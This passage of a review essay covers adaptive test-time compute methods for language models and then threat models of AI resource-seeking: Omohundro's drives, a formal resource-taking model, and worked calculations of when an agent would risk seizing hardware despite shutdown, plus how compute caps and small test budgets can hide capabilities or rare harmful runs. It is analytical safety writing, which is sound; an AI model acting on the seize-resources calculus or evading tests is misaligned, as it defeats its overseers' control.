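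An agent can escalate how much it reads as well as how much it reasons. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (Yin and Feng, 2026) describes an agent that estimates which files an edit needs, makes the smallest plausible change, and reads more only if a check fails. It succeeded on all 121 simulated edits and cost 85% less than the most successful standard policy, but only 16% less than a policy that already adapted how much it read. The simulator held the agent's editing skill constant and always revealed failures, so these figures describe the policy rather than any agent in use. A smaller test with GPT-4o and a real software library found less unnecessary reading than the simulation did.

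### Putting a price on tokens during training

Because models choose effort poorly when asked, several groups have tried training them to do it. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, based a reward directly on the value of computation. Let $x$ be a question, $y$ its correct answer, $z$ a chain of reasoning and $l(z)$ its length in tokens. If $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to an answer and $\gamma$ is the price of a token, the reward for the reasoning is

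$$\log\pi(y\mid z,x)-\log\pi(y\mid x)-\gamma\,l(z)$$

The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer, and the last subtracts a penalty for its length. If the model already gave the correct answer a high probability, reasoning can raise that probability only slightly, so long reasoning receives a negative reward.

In each round of training, the model wrote four chains of reasoning for every question. The researchers kept those that scored above the average for that question and trained the original model on them. They ran five rounds on two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, using questions on science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. They compared the results with those of STaR, a similar method that keeps any reasoning that leads to a correct answer, whatever its length.

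The new reward cut tokens by 23% for the smaller model and 32% for the larger, with slightly higher average accuracy. But a model can save tokens by reasoning less about everything, without learning where reasoning helps. To test whether the models had learned this, De Sabbata and colleagues called a question easy if the original model could answer it without reasoning. The smaller model used 50% fewer tokens on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 34% after STaR, so it had become more selective. For the larger model the figure was 36% after either method, so it had not.

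On unfamiliar questions, the larger model's accuracy was 36.4%, compared with 40.2% for STaR, while the smaller model's was slightly higher than STaR's. Each figure has a margin of error of over 2 points, so these differences may be due to chance.

The reward also departs from the value-of-computation rule because it is based on the logarithm of the probability of a correct answer. Raising that probability from 1% to 2% earns the same reward as raising it from 50% to 100%, although the second improvement is worth 50 times as much to someone who needs the answer. A reward based on the probability itself would be closer to the rule.

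### Choosing how to think with the first token

Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to begin each response by choosing one of three modes: almost no reasoning, short reasoning or long reasoning. A wrong answer gets no reward. The reward for a correct answer starts at 1.3 in the first mode and 1.2 in the second and falls with every token, while in the long mode it is always 1. A correct answer therefore gets the highest reward in the first mode if it is up to about 800 tokens long, in the second from there to 3,000 tokens, and in the long mode beyond that.

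Such training easily collapses into a single mode. If one mode has a small early advantage, the model chooses it more often, gets more practice at it and soon stops using the others. The researchers prevented this by making the model use every mode at the start and then steering it towards the modes it underused. They also marked an answer wrong if it exceeded its mode's limit, to stop the model from choosing "short" and then reasoning at length.

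On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the trained model used 41% fewer tokens than the original (2,811 instead of 4,796), while accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. It used the quick mode mostly for the easiest problems and the long mode for the hardest. Without further training, it used 76% fewer tokens on school arithmetic, where most problems are easy, but only 12% fewer on AIME problems, where most are hard.

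Roughly three-fifths of this saving came from training the model to be brief, and two-fifths from matching the mode to the problem. Judging by models trained to always use one mode, reaching the same accuracy on MATH-500 without any choice of mode would take about 3,570 tokens, 27% more.

An earlier version with two modes failed on Countdown, a puzzle in which numbers are combined to reach a target. Correct solutions were all short, and extra reasoning did not help the model solve the remaining puzzles. The value of extra computation was therefore close to zero on every puzzle, so the model had no pattern to learn. Always choosing the short mode would have been right, but the model's "short" responses were about as long as its "long" ones.

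The model chooses whether to use the long mode only once, before it has done any reasoning. Under the value-of-computation rule, it would reconsider as it works, stopping if a problem that looked easy proved hopeless or continuing if a short attempt was nearly finished. Tokens in the long mode also carry no penalty, and the long responses got longer during training.

### Predicting success and cost along the way

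A model that can predict its own success can decide where to spend computation while it works. In *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict, at every token, the probability of each combination of final score and remaining length. The predictions use outputs that the network already computes for tokens it never writes, so they need no extra pass through the model.

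The system works on several attempts at a question in parallel, and uses the predictions to decide which to continue, which to drop and whether to start more. For a set of attempts, let $Z_i$ be the predicted score of attempt $i$ and $L_i$ its remaining length. The system looks for the set with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i Z_i\right]-\beta\left(\alpha\sum_i\mathbb{E}[L_i]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i L_i\right]\right)$$

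The penalty for computation depends on the total number of tokens and on the length of the longest attempt, which determines how long the user waits. The setting $\alpha$ determines how much each matters, and $\beta$ scales the whole penalty.

Suppose an attempt is equally likely to score 0.9 or 0.3, for an average of 0.6. The better of two such attempts averages 0.75, so a second attempt adds 0.15 and is worth running if the computation it uses is valued at less than that. If every attempt were certain to score 0.6, a second would add nothing. This is the same calculation as the value of computation, and of the four training methods, this one follows the rule most closely. It also looks further ahead than a myopic agent, because it evaluates running each attempt to its end or a planned cut-off.

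Manvi and colleagues compared the new method with majority voting, which runs a fixed number of attempts and takes the most common answer. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 65.8% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 with the new method and 53.1% with voting, using nearly the same amount of computation. Two smaller models gained 11 to 12 points with less computation. The Qwen model gained only 1 point on school arithmetic, since it was already right 91% of the time.

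The predictions are far from exact. Before the Qwen model starts writing, its predicted distribution differs from the true one by 0.46, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. By the end of an attempt, it correctly predicts whether its answer is right 88% of the time. The advantage over voting therefore comes partly from revising the decision as the predictions improve. All the training data and tests were mathematics, where a right answer is easy to define. On other tasks, the method can work only as well as its predictions.

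### One price for every question

None of these methods ensures that a service with thousands of questions stays within its total budget. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, address this by giving every question the same price of computation. The system can sample 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 answers to a question and take a majority vote. For question $x$ it chooses the number of answers $b$ that maximises

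$$\text{Acc}(x,b)-\lambda\,C(b)$$

where $\text{Acc}$ is the chance that the vote is right, $C$ is the cost and $\lambda$ is the price. A higher price never increases total spending, so the designer can raise or lower $\lambda$ until the average cost fits the budget.

Suppose a model gains 1 point for being right and loses 0.03 points for each answer it generates, and it can generate either one answer or four. If the three extra answers raise its chance of being right from 95% to 96%, they add 0.01 points on average and subtract 0.09, so one answer is enough. If they raise it from 55% to 75%, they add 0.20, so all four are worthwhile. One answer is again enough when the model has almost no chance either way, so the rule saves computation on the hardest questions as well as the easiest.

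A model's accuracy on a new question with a given number of answers is not known in advance, so Zhai and colleagues measured it on training questions by collecting 48 answers to each. They then found the best allocation of answers and trained a small classifier to predict it from features such as question length and the model's uncertainty on a first pass. With an average budget of two answers per question, DeepSeek-V3 scored 56.2% on competition problems using the classifier, compared with 51.7% when every question got two answers and 57.1% when the allocation was based on the measured accuracies.

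The comparison with equal spending favors the method, because a second answer can disagree with the first but not outvote it, so it adds nothing to accuracy. The headline gain of 12.8% for another model, Qwen2.5-7B, has a similar problem. It was measured with a budget of three answers, of which the learned policy used 2.6 on average and the equal split could use only two. The gain was 7.6% over a random allocation that used almost the full budget.

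Zhai and colleagues also state that a single price always finds the exact optimum for a given set of questions. This isn't true in general when computation can only be allotted in fixed amounts. In the earlier example of three tasks that share 10 seconds, the best plan leaves out the largest task. Any price low enough to include the two smaller tasks also includes the largest, so no price selects that plan. With hundreds of questions the loss is small, because the budget runs out partway through at most one of them.

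None of these four training experiments varied what a correct answer was worth, so they leave open the fault that the exams exposed most clearly. The pricing rule could cover it with one change, which is to multiply the accuracy by the points $v$:

$$v\,\text{Acc}(x,b)-\lambda\,C(b)$$

For the same improvement in accuracy, a question worth 15 points would justify up to 15 times as much computation as a one-point question. Fan and colleagues mention ROI-Reasoning, a method that trains models to solve or skip questions under a shared token limit, but the questions still come in a fixed order.

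## What limited computation implies for an AI agent's behaviour

Designers can use the theory of limited agents to allocate limited computation well, and some researchers also use it to forecast how AI agents will behave. They expect agents to become more consistent as they improve and to seek more computing power. They also ask how well an observer can predict an agent's behaviour from its goals and past choices. Each forecast depends on assumptions that a limited agent may not meet.

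### The argument from exploitation

Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems able to improve themselves will try to make their actions approximate rational economic behaviour, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If a driver charges $5 a trip and each move seems worth more than that to the traveller, three trips will bring the traveller back to the start, $15 poorer and still willing to pay for the same trips again.

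Competitors have an incentive to find such inconsistencies, and the losses push people and firms to correct them. Evolution has a similar effect on animals. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) points out that both processes correct only the weaknesses that somebody is already exploiting. An AI system that can examine its own design could also look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet, and would have a reason to remove them all, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". Omohundro therefore expects self-improving systems to become more rational as they acquire resources.

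The argument that circular behaviour is a fault works only if we already know something about what the agent values. If a traveller enjoys the drive, driving in circles is not a loss. Any sequence of actions maximises some utility function, such as one that gives 1 to that exact sequence and 0 to every other. Circular behaviour is a fault only if the agent values something that the behaviour uses up, such as money or time.

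### Where inconsistency should remain

Omohundro's condition about expense leaves room for a good deal of inconsistency. Suppose a fault could affect $n$ future decisions. In each one it does harm with probability $q$ and then loses $L$. Finding and repairing the fault costs $k$ once, and the more careful method adds $m$ to the cost of every decision. The repair is worthwhile only if

$$n(qL-m)>k$$

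Suppose an agent that books flights has circular preferences among three airlines, and this fault loses $2 in 1% of bookings, an average of 2 cents per booking. A repair would cost $50, plus half a cent of computation per booking. Over 10,000 bookings, the repair would save $150 after computation, more than the initial $50, so the agent should make it. Over 1,000 bookings, it would save only $15, so the agent should leave the fault alone. If the fault lost $2 in only 0.1% of bookings, the extra computation would cost more than the fault, however many bookings the agent made.

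Inconsistency should therefore remain in choices that are rare, have low stakes, or are not exploited by anyone. The last group can shrink suddenly, because a trader who discovers an inconsistency can trigger it on purpose, which raises both $n$ and $q$. An agent that deals with strangers therefore has more reason to correct its inconsistencies than one that works alone. But the trader also needs computing power to find an inconsistency. Logical inductors, for example, are safe only from traders whose trades can be computed efficiently. The agent has to find the inconsistency too, and a full consistency check is infeasible even for the 140 beliefs in Cherniak's example.

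An agent can also stop the losses without settling its preferences. If the traveller starts in Chicago and refuses to return to any city they have paid to leave, they will make two trips and stop in Memphis. The traveller only has to remember a short list of cities. An observer would see no exploitable behaviour, although the preferences are still circular.

Full consistency may not be a good target, since Camara's theorem shows that for some objectives a fast agent does better by violating the axioms. Most language models are also trained by their developers rather than redesigning themselves, and training corrects an inconsistency only if it lowers the reward, much as competition corrects only the weaknesses that somebody exploits.

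### Whether models make the same mistake twice

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured a different kind of consistency: whether a model that gets something wrong goes wrong in the same way each time. They ran each task at least 30 times and split the model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is the error in the model's average result, and variance is the scatter of individual runs around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

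On programming tasks, the researchers scored each automatic test of the agent's code as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If an agent passes a test in 24 of 30 runs, its average score is 0.8, so the squared bias is $0.2^2=0.04$, the variance is $0.8\times0.2=0.16$, and the error-incoherence is 80%. If it passes in only 6 runs, the squared bias is 0.64, the variance is still 0.16, and the error-incoherence is 20%. For a single test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate, so an agent that gets better at a test becomes more "incoherent" on it until it stops failing altogether.

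The study covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 software repairs, and questions such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. In every setting, errors were more random on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

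Longer tasks also tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared runs of above-median length with the other runs on the same task. Average accuracy was similar in the two groups, but the errors in the longer runs were considerably more random. Two agents can have the same average accuracy and still differ in how random their errors are. An agent that always passes one test and always fails another has an error-incoherence of 0, while one that passes each of them half the time has an error-incoherence of 50%.

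More computation doesn't necessarily make a model more erratic. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget, accuracy improved and the errors of every model except Sonnet 4 became slightly less random. The questions may also help explain the long runs. According to *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, a long chain of reasoning can probably make more of the answer choices look plausible than a short one can, whichever model is answering.

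If errors are mostly random, an agent can reduce them by answering several times and averaging. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As statistical theory predicts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size. If the squared bias were 0.04 and the variance 0.16, averaging four answers would cut the total error from 0.20 to 0.08, and averaging sixteen would cut it to 0.05, but no number of answers would bring it below the squared bias of 0.04. An agent acting in the world usually can't average its attempts, because it can't undo the first before making a second.

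Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. Their errors on the hardest questions tended to be more random, but that trend was noisy and the Llama 3 models did not follow it on general knowledge. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the correct target before they could reach it reliably.

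Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the study's measure of incoherence cannot support this conclusion. Under that measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost entirely incoherent even though it hardly ever goes wrong, while a broken program that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. A co-author of the study replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially of superintelligent systems.

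An agent with a fixed goal can also make random errors. In the information-theoretic model, an agent choosing among options worth 10, 8 and 0 with $\beta=0.5$ misses the best option 27% of the time, even though its utility function never changes. If we scored it only on whether it picked the best option, its error-incoherence would be 73%. Hägele and colleagues also believe that, for the tasks they used, training rewarded something close to what the developers intended. They worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve.

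The study therefore gives good evidence that mistakes on long tasks vary from run to run, but little evidence about whether an agent's preferences are consistent. A commenter on RobertM's post gives a better reason to doubt that agents become more consistent as they become more capable. Someone who learns new theorems from a textbook can solve more problems, but may not yet see how the theorems relate to the rest of mathematics. An agent that gains abilities this way could acquire new inconsistencies as fast as it repairs old ones.

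### What more computing power is worth

Unlike a perfectly rational agent, an agent with limited computation may benefit from a faster processor. The resource-utility curve gives the most it should pay for one. For a small increase in resources, this limit is the slope of the curve times the amount added. For a large increase, it is the difference between the curve's height before and after the increase.

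The machine with three decision procedures should give up at most 0.205 per decision to go from normal to double speed, and at most 0.1225 to double its speed again. Even an infinitely fast processor could not raise its average above 0.7, the quality of its best procedure. The total worth giving up grows with the number of decisions ahead, so a machine that expects a thousand decisions should give up at most 205 for the first doubling. An agent that already acts perfectly, like the one that uses a nine-entry table to find food on a grid, should give up nothing for more speed.

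Omohundro's standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors. Because it values nothing else, Omohundro expects it to break into computers and rob banks if that would help.

Omohundro argues that systems with limited computation have such drives almost as strongly as fully rational ones, and gives the example of insects, which are expert at avoiding predators even though their responses are entirely preprogrammed. But insects behave this way because evolution selected for it, not because they worked out that staying alive serves their goals. A simple AI program would acquire computing power in the same way only if its designer or its training had favoured programs that did.

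Without such selection, an agent will seek computing power only if it has a goal that more computation would serve, can foresee this, and can plan how to get it. The gain must also outweigh what the agent gives up to get it, including any harm that its goals count as a loss. Foreseeing the gain is difficult because an agent can't know exactly what it would do with more computation without carrying that computation out. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) treats this as a design problem and proposes agents that learn a model of themselves, which they can use to evaluate increases in their own resources.

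### A formal model of taking resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned Omohundro's argument into a mathematical model. The world consists of separate regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives to the final state of each:

$$U(s)=\sum_i U_i(s_i)$$

At each step, the agent divides its stock of resources among the regions. The actions it can take in a region depend on the resources it puts there, and some actions yield new resources. The agent is indifferent to a region if $U_i$ is the same for every state of that region, so one might expect it to leave such a region alone.

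Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an agent indifferent to a region will often not leave it alone. Suppose the agent can extract resources from the region without permanently using up any of its own, and can use them to do better elsewhere than it otherwise could. Then every optimal plan involves taking resources from the region. An agent that cares about the region a little will still take resources whenever the gain elsewhere is greater than $\Delta_i$, the difference between the best and worst values the region can have for it.

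Their example is a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, destroying it to gain one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region. Suppose region A has four 0s, each worth 1 if changed to a 1, and region B has four 1s, each worth $w$. If the agent leaves B alone, it has to burn two of A's bits to change the other two, so it gets a utility of 2 from A. If it burns all of B, it can change all four of A's bits and get 4. The extra gain in A is 2 and the loss in B is $4w$, so the agent destroys B whenever $w$ is below one half, even if it gives B some weight.

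The theorems are simple, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge, but they make the assumptions explicit. An argument that a powerful agent would ignore a region has to show that taking the region's resources would use up more resources than it yields, not just that resources are more plentiful elsewhere. The model also allows trade, but the agent trades only when that brings it more than taking the resources by other means.

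The main weakness is that the agent in the model always finds the best plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say the model is not suitable for working out when a particular limited agent would start to behave like this. It can represent computing power only crudely, for example by letting the agent act more often once it holds certain resources. They suggest a model of limited agents might reveal further common goals, including computing power and knowledge of mathematical facts that are hard to compute.

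Simon's satisficing might restrain an agent, since one that stops at "good enough" has less use for extra resources. But it may not be safe, because an agent could reach a satisfactory result by building a second agent that maximises, and the satisficing rule does not exclude this.

Risk can be a stronger restraint. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that an AI system unsure of winning a conflict with humanity is less of a threat because it is less likely to succeed and has less reason to try. How much risk is worth taking depends on the curve. Suppose the three-procedure machine runs at double speed and could try to seize enough hardware to run at four times normal speed, but its owners would shut it down if it failed. Doing nothing is worth 0.455 per decision, success 0.5775 and failure 0, so it should try only if its chance of success is above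 79%.

### Predicting an agent that only roughly maximises

If an agent pursued a known goal perfectly and had accurate beliefs, an observer could predict its choices by working out the best action. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, examine how far this works in a new situation, where nobody has yet seen the agent act. The observer knows how the agent's options turned out in the original setting and assumes that the agent has learned this too. But many models of the world fit the same observations, and the observer doesn't know which one the agent uses, so a prediction is safe only if it is true under all of them.

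In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments whose results also depend on the patient's blood pressure. In the original setting, 40% of patients have blood pressure at a certain level. For them, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. Doctors then give everyone a second drug that fixes blood pressure at that level. Treatment 1 is better by 50 percentage points for the original 40%, which adds 20 points to its average advantage across all patients. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond at that level, so they could raise or lower the average by up to 60 points. The system may therefore believe that treatment 1 is better by as much as 80 points or worse by as much as 40, and an observer cannot predict its choice.

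Bellot and colleagues extend the analysis to agents that only approximately maximise expected utility. Such an agent reliably rejects an option only if another is better by more than some threshold $\lambda$. In the medical example, let $s$ be the share of patients who already had the fixed blood pressure, and let $a$ and $b$ be the success rates of treatments 1 and 0 among them. The observer can be sure that the agent will reject treatment 0 only if

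$$s(a-b)-(1-s)>\lambda$$

With success rates of 100% and 50%, a perfect maximiser is predictable when $s$ is above two-thirds. If the agent overlooks differences of up to 0.2, $s$ must be above 80%. The observer therefore needs more relevant data to predict a less rational agent, and should be most confident where the stakes are large. This agrees with the information-theoretic model, in which large errors disappear first.

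Other departures from the ideal widen the range further. If the agent's beliefs about the original setting may be off by up to 0.1, the worst case for treatment 1 falls from −0.4 to −0.55. If the agent cares about a substitute for recovery that is present in at least 90% of recoveries, the worst case is −0.64. And if the agent knows only that something will change the patients' blood pressure, but not how, the observer cannot rule out any choice, regardless of the earlier data. Observing the agent in several settings narrows the range.

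### Cutting computing power, and testing with too little

Developers might try to restrain an agent by limiting its computing power. How well this works depends on where the agent is on its resource-utility curve. Slowing the three-procedure machine from four times normal speed to double speed lowers its value by about a fifth. Halving the speed again lowers its value by 45%, and halving it once more removes over half of what is left. For a language model whose score grows logarithmically with its token budget, halving the budget may lower the score by only a few points, which makes little difference to a model that scores 80%.

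Cutting an AI agent's computation does more to prevent long tasks than short ones. Based on the AI Security Institute's estimates for cybersecurity tasks, cutting the best models' token budget to one-twentieth would have ruled out some long attacks but not short ones. An agent can also make up for part of a cut by using more efficient algorithms, which Omohundro expects self-improving systems to look for anyway.

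Cutting an agent's computing power may also give it a stronger reason to seek more. If the three-procedure machine runs at normal speed instead of double speed, it has less to lose by trying to seize the extra hardware. The minimum chance of success that would justify an attempt falls from 79% to 43%. This matters only for agents that can plan such an attempt, which are also the ones developers would most want to restrain.

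Tests with small budgets can make an agent look less capable than it will be in use. If the Institute had stopped its 20-hour simulated attack at 10 million tokens, for example, no model would have completed it. Models that can extrapolate beyond the lengths used in training may improve further with larger budgets than anyone has tested.

The number of attempts matters too, especially if failures are mostly random. An agent that succeeds in 5% of its runs has a 60% chance of failing every run in a ten-run test. A user who makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success, which is useful if success is easy to recognise. Tests can also miss rare misbehaviour. If an agent does something harmful in one run out of a thousand, a test of 100 runs will miss it 90% of the time, but a million runs in use will produce about a thousand cases.

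A small computation budget can also hide what an agent would do with more time to plan. An agent that needs a million tokens to work out how to get more computing power will show no sign of trying in a test that allows it 100,000.
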